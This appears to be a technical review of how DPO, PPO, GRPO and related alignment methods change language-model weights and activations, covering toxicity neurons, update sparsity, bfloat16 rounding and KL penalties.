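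Patching all four groups lowered toxicity in GPT-2 more than DPO did. The groups exclude every neuron that contributed more to toxicity after DPO, which helps explain the larger drop. In GPT-2, 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO and 42% contributed more. In the other three models, 52% to 53% contributed less. The correlation between a neuron's shift in activation and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004, and Yang and colleagues call the shifts largely random. DPO's effect on toxicity is therefore the small net result of many changes that mostly cancel out.

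The four groups depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions, roughly for curses, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of the value vectors they examined in GPT-2 were toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another, so the four groups no longer made sense. But the main finding, that the 128 toxic neurons can't reproduce DPO's effect, is based on toxicity scores and doesn't depend on the groups.

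### Evidence from larger models

The revised study supports the finding that DPO makes small changes to many neurons. DPO lowered toxicity scores from about 0.5 to between 0.22 and 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and in each model the change was spread over the whole network. Shifting the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% in the direction expected to reduce toxicity, without any training, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same score as DPO, 0.241, but somewhat lowered the quality of its text.

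These runs differed from the original one in two settings. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times that of Lee and colleagues, and added a separate KL penalty to the DPO loss. They adjusted the penalty for each model to keep its general language ability the same. The diffuse pattern therefore also appears at a higher learning rate, but the penalty may have helped produce it. Yang and colleagues think regularization is the likely cause.

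Evidence from a larger model also supports a consistent offset. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on general preference data and compared its final hidden states with those of the original. For most held-out prompts, the shift between the two had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average shift. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden states brought its behavior close to the original's.

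Raina and colleagues argue that this follows from the DPO loss. For a single next word, the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred word $w$ and the rejected word $l$ is $h\cdot(e_w-e_l)$, where $h$ is the final hidden state, so the loss pushes $h$ along $e_w-e_l$. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the two words differ from one training pair to the next, so the formula alone does not imply a common direction. For whole answers, the formula is exact only at the first position where the two answers differ. The common direction is therefore an experimental result, and it could come from the preference data, which repeatedly reward similar qualities. Raina and colleagues also conclude that DPO teaches models to behave and not to believe, but they measured the geometry of hidden states, which is weak evidence about belief.

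How easily the toxicity returns seems to vary with the model. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DPO models on ten toxic examples. On prompts from outside the training data, GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score rose from 0.224 to 0.357 (0.513 before DPO), while Gemma-2B's rose from 0.244 to 0.304 (0.486 before DPO). This fits the earlier comparison, in which Lee and colleagues recovered less of the original toxicity in Llama-2 than in the smaller GPT-2.

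### An early comparison of DPO and PPO

*A Comparative Analysis of Direct Preference Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization*, by Arike, Mendez and colleagues, came out of a 2023 research hackathon, before the toxicity studies. It compared the two algorithms by training Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier built on GPT-2 scored the continuations. For DPO, the most positive continuation of each opening was used as the preferred answer and the least positive as the rejected one.

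They trained a model twice with each algorithm, starting from the original model each time. The first runs used 25,000 examples, but text length and the number of continuations differed between algorithms. The second runs used 10,000 examples and matched these settings across algorithms, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ throughout. DPO's $\beta$ and PPO's target for the KL divergence were both 0.1, but these values don't impose the same limit.

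In the first runs, the two algorithms moved the weights by similar amounts, but PPO moved the biases (the constants added inside each layer) much further. In the matched runs, PPO moved both the weights and the biases further. DPO's changes were similar in the two runs, while PPO's varied widely. Arike and colleagues had expected DPO to make more efficient updates, but concluded that their data did not strongly support this.

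They also switched off attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention block, one at a time. The PPO model was less affected than the DPO model in the first runs, but not clearly so in the matched runs. Heads with general functions, such as attending to the previous word, worked much as before under both algorithms. In the first PPO model, one extra head in layer 4 attended to words that express sentiment, such as "excellent". This observation is based on attention patterns for a few prompts.

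The results are too preliminary to establish a difference between the algorithms. Both models from the first runs did worse at the task than the untrained model, so their internal changes don't show how successful training works. Each algorithm had only one run per setting, and PPO's large swings suggest that random variation may be considerable. At least one measurement also looks faulty, because the average change in activations was identical for positive and negative reviews to the twelfth decimal place. Arike and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and ask for many more runs with different settings.

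### What the study of one algorithm can show

The GPT-2 experiments show one way DPO can reduce toxicity, and that it can do so without removing the toxic vectors. Because they tested only DPO, they can't show that DPO was necessary for the small, diffuse changes. They also can't show that it acts the same way on other behaviors, such as refusing requests or using context.

Sepahvand and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison by training GPT-2 models and Gemma-2B on the toxicity pairs from Lee and colleagues, using DPO and several alternatives. One alternative was Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a related method that focuses on making rejected answers less likely. Another was their own method, REPO, which trains the model until a small classifier can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic text from the model's internal representations. On a sample prompt, DPO and NPO produced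 weak changes across many layers and words, while REPO produced strong changes in late layers, almost entirely at the toxic words. Weak, widespread changes are therefore not unique to DPO, though they may be typical of methods that train on output probabilities.

With all three methods, activations changed most in the most toxic and most anti-toxic neurons. This can be consistent with the near-zero correlation that Yang and colleagues found between the signed shift and alignment, because a linear correlation can miss a pattern in which both ends of the scale change a lot and the middle changes little. The toxic neurons may well change more than average and still explain only a small part of the effect, since there are so few of them.

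The effect of DPO also depends on the preference data. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compares DPO using labels from a separate text classifier with DPO using labels from probes that read the model's own activations. The researchers then trained new probes to detect toxicity and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new probes scored 0.770 after DPO with the text classifier, but 0.926 after DPO with one probe and 0.992 with ten. DPO therefore does not always keep information about toxicity easy to read from the activations, and how much remains easy to read depends on what labels the preference pairs.

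Researchers comparing SFT with DPO would need to compare the models at similar toxicity scores, as well as on the same pairs. When Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small only to reproduce the non-toxic answers, its toxicity score fell from 0.512 to 0.445, a far smaller drop than DPO achieved in GPT-2 Medium. If an SFT model and a DPO model differ that much in behavior, an internal difference between them may only reflect how much toxicity each has lost.

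## How many weights change under seven algorithms

DPO barely moved GPT-2's weights on average, but that average doesn't show how many weights changed. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the changed weights in public models trained with seven algorithms. All seven left most weights unchanged, while SFT changed nearly all of them. Later experiments traced much of this difference to the learning rate and to the number format in which models store their weights, although it had first looked specific to reinforcement learning (a term the paper also applies to DPO and other offline methods).

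The measure is update sparsity:

$$\mathrm{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1)=1-\frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its two stored values differed by at most 0.00001. A sparse update doesn't make the model sparse, because unchanged weights keep their old values rather than becoming zero.

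### Counts from public models

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models from before and after each training stage. Besides the algorithms already described, they included PRIME, an on-policy method that also trains a reward model to score the steps of an answer. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar later looked up the learning rates used to train the same models.

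| Algorithm | Trained model | Training answers | Learning rate | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | offline | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | offline | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | offline | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | offline | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 81.2% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | offline | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 86.5% (doubtful) |
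| ORPO | Mistral 7B | offline | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 76.9% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | on-policy | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | on-policy | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | on-policy | not disclosed | 86.0% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | on-policy | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 77.0% |

The share of unchanged weights ranges from 68.5% to 96.0%. It was only 6% to 15% after SFT in the three models Mukherjee and colleagues examined. The SimPO figure probably belongs to another model, because the paper's appendix gives 76.4% for the model named here and 86.5% for one with a different starting point.

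The table shows that sparse updates are common across algorithms, but it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the starting model, data and length of training, which also vary. Sparsity differs by 14 percentage points between the two DPO models, 15 between the two KTO models and more than 17 between the two GRPO models. The four models trained on-policy range from 68.5% to 86.0% sparsity and the six offline models from about 76% to 96%, so on-policy training does not stand out as especially sparse.

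DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without SFT, for more than 8,000 steps. The update was still sparse, so sparsity does not require an earlier SFT stage. Mukherjee and colleagues also take this as evidence that longer training does not eventually change every weight. In a PRIME run with 21 saved checkpoints, sparsity fell during training and then leveled off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is weaker evidence about duration because its learning rate is unknown, and many steps at a very low rate could move the weights no further than a few steps at a higher one.

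### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model twice to test whether the changed weights were sufficient for the new behavior. The first run could change every weight. The second used the same starting model, data and settings, but at each step they set the gradient to zero for every weight that the first run had left unchanged. They did this for DPO on Tulu 3 8B and for PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

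The restricted runs scored slightly higher than the full ones. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for the full run. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2 on 500 mathematical problems, compared with 69.8 for the full run. For each algorithm, the restricted and full runs also ended with similar weights. Within a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and within 0.0001 all of them matched.

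Part of this agreement is automatic, because any weight that the first run left unchanged and the second run froze will match. If the DPO run left about 81% of its weights unchanged, as in the public Tulu model, then only about two thirds of the remaining weights matched. The looser tolerance is hard to interpret. At DPO's learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, moving a weight by 0.0001 takes about 200 full steps in the same direction, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how many weights moved that far in the first run.

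The experiment shows that training could leave the other weights frozen without harming performance, but establishing that the selected weights were special would require a third run that trains only the same number of randomly chosen weights.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how much the changed weights overlap between two runs. They calculated the share of the first run's changed weights that the second run also changed, and the reverse. If each run changed a random set of weights, the first share would equal the fraction of all weights that the second run changed.

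When two DPO runs used different random seeds, about 60.5% of the weights changed in each run also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. The most demanding comparison varied the seed, the data and the algorithm together, with DPO and PRIME both starting from the same Eurus model. PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, against 23.0% expected by chance, and DPO changed 33.2% of the weights that PRIME changed, against 12.9% expected by chance. Both algorithms changed about 7.6% of the model's weights in common, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

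The shared set suggests that the starting model influences which weights change, whichever algorithm trains it. These weights need not have a common function, because small weights get a new stored value more easily than large ones, so even two unrelated updates to the same model would overlap more than chance predicts. The figures also don't show whether DPO and PRIME differ by more than two runs of one algorithm would. The seed comparison can't serve as the baseline because it used another starting model and its runs changed far more weights.

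A third comparison in the same experiment varied the dataset while keeping the algorithm, starting model and batch size the same. Starting from Tulu 3 8B after SFT, DPO left 63.3% of the weights unchanged when trained on the Tulu preference data and 85.4% when trained on pairs made from PRIME's mathematical answers. Changing the dataset therefore shifted sparsity by 22 points, five times the gap between the published Tulu 3 8B DPO and Eurus-2 PRIME models. Part of this shift may come from the number of training steps, since each run made one pass through its data and the datasets may differ in size.

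### DPO on unfamiliar answers, SFT on familiar ones

Mukherjee and colleagues proposed that sparsity depends mainly on whether the training answers are in-distribution, meaning close to what the policy would write itself. They reasoned that learning from an answer should require little change if the policy already gives it a high probability. PPO, GRPO and PRIME meet this condition because they sample answers from the policy. DPO and KTO often come close because developers first train the model on similar data with SFT. Ordinary SFT uses answers from people or other models, to which the policy may give a low probability.

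They tested this idea by reversing the usual pairing of method and data. They applied the SFT loss to familiar data through rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own filtered answers. They also examined DPO on answers that SFT had not prepared the model for.

| Method | Model | Familiar answers? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's filtered answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 91.2% |
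| The same, repeated in rounds (RAFT++) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | yes | 69.4% |
| DPO | Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | yes | 81.4% |
| SFT | Llama-3.1-8B | no | 6.8% |
| DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | no | 6.8% |
| DPO | Zephyr 7B | no | 7.7% |

DPO and SFT each gave both sparse and dense updates, which is strong evidence against treating sparsity as characteristic of the algorithm.

The paper's text gives 6.8% for Zephyr, but its table gives 7.7%, with 6.8% for both Llama rows, so the text probably repeats a number from the wrong row. The identical Llama figures for SFT and DPO could be another copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, since all three values are close to 7%.

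The evidence that familiarity is the cause is weaker. The rows come from different models and training recipes, and the comparison doesn't hold the learning rate or the number of steps constant. Mukherjee and colleagues also don't list a starting model for Zephyr. If they measured from its pretrained base, the count would include changes from any SFT stage before DPO. They considered other explanations too, and found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to sparsity.

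### How bfloat16 hides changes

A bfloat16 number has seven bits for its fraction, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The spacing is smaller for numbers closer to zero. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so when a developer saves the model in bfloat16, a weight of that size keeps its old stored value unless training has moved it by roughly half that distance, 0.00006. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, this takes about 60 full steps in the same direction.

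Near 0.001, stored values are only about 0.0000076 apart, so a movement of 0.000004, which rounding would hide in a large weight, can change the stored value. But the new value differs from the old one by less than 0.00001, so the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used counts the weight as unchanged.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. They call a weight unchanged if

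$$|\hat w-w|\le 0.001\cdot\max(|w|,|\hat w|)$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are its stored values before and after training. Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, apart from extremely small numbers near zero, so the test amounts to asking whether the stored values are identical.

The share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the test. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the fixed tolerance in *Sparsity Curse* and found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematical model trained with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues used the bfloat16-aware test and found 53.8%. Nearly a quarter of the model's weights had therefore changed in storage, but by too little for the fixed tolerance to detect. For DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, a programming model with the same starting point, the two figures are 70.3% and 45.5%.

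The same problem appears in the appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues, who repeated the count on their own models with a tolerance of 0.00000001, small enough to detect almost any stored change. The share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in the PPO model and from 96.0% to 71.8% in the Eurus KTO model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in the DeepSeekMath GRPO model. The tolerance also affects the order of the algorithms. The KTO model had the sparsest update in the main table, which used the looser tolerance, but with the stricter one it had a smaller unchanged share than both DPO models (76.0% and 87.6%).

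Under the better test, reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT in most models. Zhu and colleagues found 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged after SFT, and 36.3% to 91.7% after RLVR. But the ranges can overlap. With the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues found 60.4% of weights unchanged in MiniMath, an SFT model, and only 46.5% in a reinforcement learning model, although the two started from different models.

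### Gradients reach almost every weight

Mukherjee and colleagues described the unchanged weights as largely untouched by training. For PRIME, they reported that about 72% of the weights never received an update and another 8% received updates that canceled out. They inferred this from saved checkpoints, in which a weight that received no gradient looks the same as one whose movement was too small to appear in bfloat16.

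In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, using a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and four random seeds. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but about 99% also kept the same bfloat16 value because most updates were too small to change it. The median weight in these models has a magnitude between 0.01 and 0.02, and a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 typical Adam updates in a consistent direction to reach a new stored value.

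The 99% refers to a single step, so it isn't comparable with the figures for whole training runs. Over many steps, the number of weights that change depends on how the software stores them. With pure bfloat16 storage, a step too small to change the value is lost. Most current software instead keeps a more precise copy in float32, a 32-bit format, and rounds it to bfloat16 for each computation. Small steps then add up in the float32 copy. A weight whose final bfloat16 value is unchanged may have moved at every step and ended up close to where it began.

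More precise storage should therefore reveal many changes. Shenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment in which sparsity mostly or entirely disappeared with float32, according to both Zhu and colleagues and Miahi and Belilovsky. Zhu and colleagues add that performance did not improve. In their own test, they raised the learning rate so that more movements would exceed the rounding threshold, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

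Zhu and colleagues nevertheless think that rounding is only part of the explanation. Their training software kept the optimizer's state in float32, so small steps could accumulate. Even so, independent runs concentrated their visible changes in similar parts of the weight matrices. Zhu and colleagues think low precision exaggerates existing differences in how far weights move by turning the smaller movements into zeros.

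### Learning rate, sampling and optimizer

Learning rates may explain the contrast between SFT and the other methods more simply. Among the rates that Piskorz and colleagues collected, the median was $5\times10^{-6}$ for the three SFT models and $5\times10^{-7}$ for the nine other models with known rates. SFT therefore typically took steps about ten times as large, and larger steps cross more rounding thresholds.

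Piskorz and colleagues used distillation to separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of the source of the answers. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. Either model can write the answers on which the two are compared, while the rest of the training stays the same. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B students for 150 steps on three reasoning tasks, with three seeds per setting, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.000001.

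At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 85.3% to 89.6% of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 51.9% to 60.0% at $5\times10^{-5}$. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers had a much smaller effect. Contrary to the usual expectation, training on the teacher's answers gave updates at least as sparse as training on the student's own in every matched comparison. When Piskorz and colleagues tried six learning rates on an arithmetic task, sparsity fell roughly linearly as the rate rose, whichever model had written the answers.

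This is good evidence that on-policy sampling does not by itself produce sparse updates. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training on familiar answers does, because the teacher and student came from the same model family, so the teacher's answers may have been fairly familiar to the student. Piskorz and colleagues partly addressed this by generating answers that exaggerated the differences between the two models, and sparsity still followed the learning rate. However, they did not compare DPO with GRPO, and distillation gives the student a target for every possible next token, which is much more information than a preference or a reward provides.

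Miahi and Belilovsky also found that training on older answers had little effect on how many weights changed. In most of their runs, the policy generated new answers for every step, but in one experiment they reused answers for up to 32 steps. More than 98.5% of the weights still kept their stored values at each step.

The learning rate cannot explain the results for every model in the original study either. One ORPO model used $8\times10^{-6}$, a higher rate than two of the three SFT models, and still left 76.9% of its weights unchanged. A second ORPO model left only 53.2% unchanged. The number of steps also affects how far weights can move. The students in the distillation experiment trained at a high learning rate but for only 150 steps, so even at $10^{-5}$ a typical weight could move by no more than about 0.0015.

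The optimizer can matter even more. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compares AdamW, which scales the step separately for each weight, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight's gradient. In reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 10% of the weights and SGD only 0.01%. The share of weights left unchanged also fell during training with AdamW but hardly at all with SGD. RMSProp, which also scales the step for each weight, gave results similar to AdamW's, which suggests that this scaling accounts for much of the difference.

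On present evidence, update sparsity therefore can't identify which algorithm trained a model. It varies widely within DPO and within SFT, and researchers can change it by adjusting the learning rate or optimizer without changing the loss function. A low count of changed weights after GRPO or DPO may still be a real property of the trained model.

### A few preference pairs can dominate DPO's update

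The DPO loss may still lead to another kind of sparsity, in the training data. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, asked how much each preference pair contributes to the final update. They used an approximation in which the model's log-probabilities change linearly with its weights. Each pair $i$ then pushes the weights in a fixed direction $\Phi_i$, and the total update is

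$$\Delta\theta=\sum_i A_i\Phi_i,\qquad A_i=\int_0^T\sigma(-h_i(t))\,dt$$

The direction $\Phi_i$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected answers at the start of training. The coefficient $A_i$ is the sum of the pair's weight over the whole run. This weight shrinks as the DPO margin $h_i$ grows, so difficult pairs contribute most.

If some change to the weights can rank every pair correctly, the direction of the update approaches the one that maximizes the smallest margin. Only the pairs at that smallest margin determine this direction. Sasaki and Sato call them support pairs, by analogy with support vector machines, a classical classification method. They prove that there are at most $\lambda_{\max}(K)/\gamma^2$ support pairs, where $K$ is the matrix of dot products between the pairs' directions, $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is its largest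 eigenvalue, and $\gamma$ is the largest value the smallest margin can take for an update of length 1. For 100 pairs, the bound was 14 in GPT-2 Small and 11 in GPT-2 Medium.

They found a similar concentration in larger models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on preference data and tracked $A_i$ for 1,000 pairs. If all pairs contributed equally, the top 10% of pairs would account for 10% of the total. After one pass through the data, the top 10% accounted for 11.8% in Llama and 11.2% in Mistral. After three passes, the shares were 52.5% and 43.8%. The two GPT-2 models needed 1,000 passes to reach about 40% and 44%.

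This explanation is limited because the shares were nearly equal after the first pass, and the DPO run in Mukherjee and colleagues' retraining experiment made only one pass through its data. However, a larger dataset also means more steps per pass. Having few influential pairs doesn't mean that few weights change, because a single pair can affect the whole model.

Sasaki and Sato connect the two by assuming that each $\Phi_i$ is sparse. The preferred and rejected answers often begin with the same tokens, whose gradients cancel in the difference. In five models, 91% to 95% of the entries in a representative DPO direction were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT, which has no rejected answer to subtract. These percentages describe gradient entries at the start of training, not weights that stayed the same.

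The step from sparse gradients to sparse updates is the weakest part of the argument. The theory covers plain gradient descent, in which a tiny gradient produces a tiny change. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a small but consistent gradient can still produce a step of nearly the full learning rate. The bound on the number of changed weights is also loose, because it multiplies the number of support pairs by the number of nonzero entries per pair. For GPT-2 Small, 14 pairs with about 9% nonzero entries each would allow every weight to change. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail during long training, and that the cancellation may vanish when the two answers share little text.

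They also tested adding two separately trained updates to the same model. With GPT-2 Medium, combining an update for helpfulness with one for harmlessness lowered performance on helpfulness by 0.027 after DPO and by 0.110 after SFT. Wu and colleagues found instead that merging two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made them worse at school mathematics, while merging two SFT models made them better. Both DPO and reinforcement learning had produced sparse updates, so the number of changed weights does not predict how well two updates combine.

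## Training with and without a KL penalty

Lee and colleagues conjectured that the KL term in alignment objectives keeps weight changes small and spreads them over all layers. If so, internal differences that seem to come from the choice of algorithm could come from the KL penalty, which only some algorithms include. Experiments without the penalty give this conjecture little support so far, but researchers have compared very few internal properties in them.

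### Where the reference model enters

| Method | Where the reference model appears | Answers on which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | in the reward for each token | the policy's own |
| GRPO | in a separate term of the loss | the policy's own |
| DPO | in the log-ratios, scaled by $\beta$ | fixed preference pairs |
| SimPO, ORPO, DAPO | nowhere | none |

In PPO, the KL penalty on one token also affects the tokens before it, because a token's advantage includes later rewards. A token therefore gets less credit if it leads to tokens that are much more likely under the trained model than under the reference model.

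GRPO's KL penalty adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to each sampled token's weight in the gradient, an amount that depends only on that token's own probability under the policy and the reference model. If the token has become more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty subtracts at most $\beta$. With $\beta=0.04$, a token with an advantage of 1 keeps a weight of at least 0.96, however far its probability has risen. A token that has become ten times less likely gains 0.36, but the policy seldom samples such tokens. The penalty matters most when all answers in a group have the same reward, because the whole gradient then comes from the penalty.

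The two penalties also measure divergence in different directions. PPO's penalty estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. GRPO's gradient, averaged over sampled tokens, lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ at each position, because the denominator of its ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ cancels the probability of sampling the token. The two divergences are nearly equal while the models are close, and differ more as the policy moves away from the reference.

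### Why DPO limits divergence only indirectly

DPO's loss depends only on the log-ratios of the two answers in each training pair, so the policy's probabilities for all other answers can change without directly affecting the loss.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can fail badly when the reference model doesn't cover every answer the policy might give. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model gives only the first two. Suppose it gives each a probability of 0.5, both have a true reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The best policy is then the reference model. A policy that gives each of the first two answers a probability of 0.452 has the same DPO loss, because both log-ratios are −0.1 and their difference is still zero. Its implied rewards, $\beta$ times the log-ratios, are −0.01, very close to the true rewards.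 But the remaining probability of 0.095 goes to the third answer, which the reference model never gives, so the KL divergence is infinite.

A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the third answer had a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, the divergence would be about 1.7. The divergence could become much larger, because the first two answers could lose nearly all their probability together without changing the DPO loss.

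Online training with a KL penalty prevents this, because the penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. Suppose the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference model has no divergence and an average reward of at least $-R'$, so the best policy must reach at least $-R'$ after subtracting its penalty. Its average reward is at most $R'$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

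With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is 40, which is loose but finite. It applies to the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, but not to every policy reached during training.

This difference explains why offline methods need broader coverage of answers than online ones. DPO needs the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to stay bounded for every possible policy, while online training needs this only for policies within the divergence limit. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the best policy's answers would not be enough, though Raheja and Pochhi report this weaker requirement.

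They also tested a remedy called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on answers the policy generates during training. On a summarization task with three seeds per setting, HyPO lowered the divergence compared with DPO, from 44.9 to 27.1 in a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the smaller DPO model had diverged by an average of at least 0.85 per token. HyPO also raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4% in the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% in the larger one. The DPO term therefore allowed considerable divergence in practice, though these figures measure the models' outputs, not their weights.

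### Removing the penalty from GRPO

Mukherjee and colleagues tested how the KL penalty affects weights by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without the penalty. With the penalty, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with 68.8% without it. This difference is much smaller than the 22-point shift they saw when they changed the dataset in DPO training. Their description suggests that the run without the penalty may also have dropped gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient. If so, removing both had little effect on the share of weights that stayed unchanged.

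The paper reports that SimPO, which has no reference model, also produces sparse updates. The ORPO and PRIME models in its survey had no KL penalty either, and their sparsity was well within the range for the other methods. This is weaker evidence than the GRPO test, because these models also differed in their starting points and data.

The GRPO test doesn't establish most of the KL penalty's internal effects. Two runs that each change 30% of the weights could change different weights, or move the same weights in different directions. One run could also move its weights much further than the other. The count also doesn't show whether the penalty preserves the model's representations. The test therefore provides little evidence about the conjecture by Lee and colleagues, which concerned the size and spread of changes under DPO.

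Varying the penalty's strength would be more informative than switching it off, but few experiments appear to do this and also measure internal change. Most measure only performance. *AGPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of GRPO, compares $\beta$ values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As $\beta$ increased, accuracy on a set of mathematical problems fell slightly, from 77.2% to 76.8% and then 76.3%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed between 96.0% and 96.6%. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) found that a stronger penalty did not consistently help or hurt performance. Because performance changed so little in the first study and showed no steady trend in the second, it is a poor guide to how the penalty affects the weights.

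### From divergence to weight change

A small change in a model's outputs does not guarantee a small change in its weights. Zhu and colleagues derive a link between the two for a single training step. Let $\Delta$ be the step, written as one long vector of weight changes. For a small step, the divergence between the new and old policies is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

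There is no linear term because the divergence is zero at $\Delta=0$ and can't be negative. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in each direction. This response is the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction the step can take, then $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\ge\mu\|\Delta\|^2$. A step with divergence of at most $K$ must therefore satisfy $\tfrac12\mu\|\Delta\|^2\le K$, approximately, which gives

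$$\|\Delta\|\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

For $K=0.005$ and $\mu=0.01$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.01/0.01}=1$. The change to any single weight matrix is part of $\Delta$, so its Frobenius norm is also at most about 1.

In a model with 7 billion weights, a step of length 1 would move each weight by about 0.000012 if spread evenly. An Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is at most about 0.08 long. With these illustrative numbers, the learning rate limits the step much more tightly than the divergence does. The real value of $\mu$ is unknown, and Zhu and colleagues consider measuring curvature directly in large reasoning models to require too much computation.

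The bound weakens quickly in flat directions, where changing the weights hardly affects the outputs. It rises to 10 with $\mu=0.0001$ and to 100 with $\mu=0.000001$. A completely flat direction has no bound. Transformers have such directions because changes to an attention block's value and output matrices can cancel exactly.

The quadratic approximation can also fail before the step reaches the bound. Suppose a policy has a single weight, the logit for one of two answers. If that answer has probability 0.99, the curvature is $0.99\times0.01$, or about 0.01. The formula then gives a divergence of about 0.005 for a step of length 1 in either direction. The true value is about 0.003 if the logit rises and 0.010 if it falls.

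The bound compares the policy with the one just before the step, not with the reference model. A thousand steps of length 1 could cancel out or take the weights a distance of 1,000 from the start. When Zhu and colleagues trained with DAPO and no KL penalty, the divergence did not explode, but it rose steadily during the run, so small steps alone did not hold the policy at a fixed distance.

### What restrains a step without a penalty

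Clipping is one possible limit on $K$. If the probability ratio of every token stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, its logarithm would be at most about 0.18, so an answer of 1,000 tokens could have a divergence of up to about 182. Zhu and colleagues show that for small steps the bound tightens from order $\varepsilon$ to order $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the clip limit.

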